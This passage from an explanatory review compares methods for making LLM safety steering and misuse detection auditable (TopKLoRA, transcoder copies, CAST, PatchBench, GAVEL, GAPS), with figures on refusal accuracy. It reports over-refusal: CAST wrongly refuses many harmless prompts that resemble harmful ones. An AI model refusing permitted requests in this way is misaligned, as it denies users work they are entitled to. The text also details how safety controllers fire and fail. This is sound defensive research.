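The largest gap for an auditor is that Masiak and colleagues didn't interpret individual units. They can show that a set of 300 units produces the hateful reply, but they don't describe what each unit responds to or adds. Labels require well-defined parts, which TopKLoRA provides, but the labelling still has to be done.

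### A readable copy made afterwards

Another option is to train the model without restriction and then fit a readable copy of what changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with the ones it had before reasoning training, then added a small set of sparse features at each layer, trained to make up the difference. The copy's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's for 9% to 14% of tokens, depending on how many features were active, compared with 39% for the model before reasoning training.

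The features were only slightly more readable than neurons. Descriptions of the features scored 0.82 to 0.84 at predicting activation on the most strongly activating texts, compared with 0.80 for descriptions of neurons and 0.50 for guessing. The feature descriptions were less accurate on ordinary activating texts, where they scored between 0.69 and 0.73.

Still, about 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total, were necessary and sufficient for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them from the copy more than halved the length of its answers without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers but slightly lowered its accuracy. This second test is essential because an auditor can learn about the original from a copy only where the two agree. TopKLoRA avoids this problem because its units are the trained adapter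 itself.

### Conditions written as rules

A more direct approach is to write the controller's condition in words. CAST, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses rules such as "refuse anything about hate speech or adult content". Reversing the comparison in a condition negates it, so a health assistant can refuse everything that isn't about health. In tests on Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, a rule against harmful requests raised refusals of those requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. However, combining rules that add refusals with rules that remove them tended to weaken the added refusals.

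The wording of a condition describes what the engineer intended, which may differ from what the model calculates. For Hermes 2 Pro, "if the input is harmful" meant that the similarity between the layer-7 activation and the condition vector was *below* 0.048. This test came from a grid search, and nobody could derive it from the word "harmful", so someone has to check that it picks out harmful inputs.

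Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a hard version of this check in *PatchBench*. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. They compared CAST with several other methods, including AlphaSteer, which learns how to scale the refusal direction and has no rule stated in words.

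| | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless neighbours answered, no steering | 98.6% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Harmless neighbours answered, CAST | 82.4% | 91.4% | 70.8% | 76.8% |
| Harmless neighbours answered, AlphaSteer | 94.2% | 95.8% | 73.8% | 94.8% |
| Harmful requests refused, CAST | 82.5% | 67.5% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Harmful requests refused, AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 73.2% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
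| Change in MMLU, CAST | −3.44 | −1.16 | −0.07 | −0.52 |
| Change in MMLU, AlphaSteer | −4.88 | −10.29 | −2.50 | −10.20 |

On Llama, CAST refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, although its MMLU score barely changed. Most of the prompts it wrongly refused on Llama had the same structure as a harmful request, while most of those on Gemma had the same words. So the same English rule stood for two different conditions, roughly "if the request is built like a harmful one" and "if it contains alarming words", and an auditor who had read only the rule would not have predicted either.

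AlphaSteer did better than CAST on both kinds of prompt in all four models, but it did more damage to general knowledge. In this comparison, the method with the readable rule therefore refused less accurately but had a smaller effect on everything else. Part of the gap may come from CAST's simple form, with one threshold and one strength, rather than from its readability.

### Rules with trained parts

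*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) made the rules more detailed by defining 23 elements, such as "create content", "threaten" and "payment tools", and combining them with "and" and "or". Its rule for phishing fires if the model is creating content and is also telling someone to click a link, telling someone to provide something, or discussing personal information. When a rule fires, an auditor can see which elements triggered it and at which tokens.

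People can criticise such a rule before running it. The rule against election propaganda fires on any created content about electoral politics, so it should also fire on a school essay about voting systems. Lipton wanted explanations to support this kind of prediction about new inputs, but the trained numbers in a CLAS controller don't allow it.

GAVEL's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless conversations) was 0.96 across nine kinds of misuse. CAST scored 0.59. An activation classifier trained on whole categories of misuse scored 0.92, so breaking a category into named parts didn't reduce accuracy here. CAST may have scored low partly because of a bad setting. On tax scams it ranked harmless conversations above scams about 92% of the time, so reversing the comparison would have made it a good detector.

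GAVEL's own figures may also be optimistic, because the same language model wrote the texts for training the elements and the conversations for testing the rules. It raised almost no false alarms on the harmless test conversations, but raised them in 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a separate collection of chats.

The rules are readable, but a recurrent neural network decides whether each element is present. If the network mistakes firm advice for a threat, the record will wrongly give a threat as the reason the rule fired, and the auditor will have to examine an ordinary trained classifier to find the error. This is still better than a single opaque decision, because each element is narrow enough to test separately. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. An engineer could use the same rules to switch steering on, but the resulting system would still need a test like PatchBench.

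A condition can be explicit and still be hard to read. GAPS steers a dimension only if its value is more likely under one bell curve than another. Anyone can check that calculation, but the complete condition is a separate test for every dimension at every token, which is too much to describe in a short sentence. On Gemma-3 4B, Fereidouni and colleagues used GAPS to lower the rate of toxic continuations under CAST from 3.70% to 2.14%, with almost no change in MMLU score.

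### Which audit questions each constraint answers

| Constraint | Question it helps with | What an auditor still lacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | When each unit acts, and how strongly | A clear meaning for most units | 10% to 27% of the gain from full training |
| TopKLoRA | Which units produce a known behaviour | Words for any unit, and a unique circuit | A larger adapter |
| Sparse copy | What training changed, in approximate terms | Certainty that the copy matches the original | 9% to 14% of top tokens differ |
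| CAST's rules | What the directions mean and why steering was switched on | Proof that the threshold matches the words | Less accurate refusals than AlphaSteer |
| GAVEL's rules | Why a rule fired, and at which tokens | The reason the network detected an element | Under 1% more running time |

TopKLoRA needs many trained parameters to produce valid circuits. With only 8 or 16 units per matrix in a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, no training run produced a circuit that passed both tests. With 64 units, every run did, but that requires about 3.2 million trained parameters per layer, or 29 million for nine layers. A CLAS controller for the larger Llama-3.1-8B trains less than half a per cent as many. Limiting how many units could be active at once also mattered, since single-layer adapters that could use all 64 together produced no valid circuit.

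Each of these performance losses is smaller than the 38 points on HarmBench that Cho and colleagues attributed to keeping one feature per token, but the tasks are too different for a real comparison.

The two constraints could also be combined. TopKLoRA's units are well defined but have no names, and in CLAS only the write directions are named, not the read directions. An engineer could freeze TopKLoRA's write directions to known concepts, train only the conditions, and then describe each condition from the messages that activate it. For the customer-service model, this might give a few dozen entries such as "adds formality when the message contains slang". A PatchBench-style test could then check each entry, for this one using messages that contain the same slang but call for a casual reply, and formal messages on the same subject.
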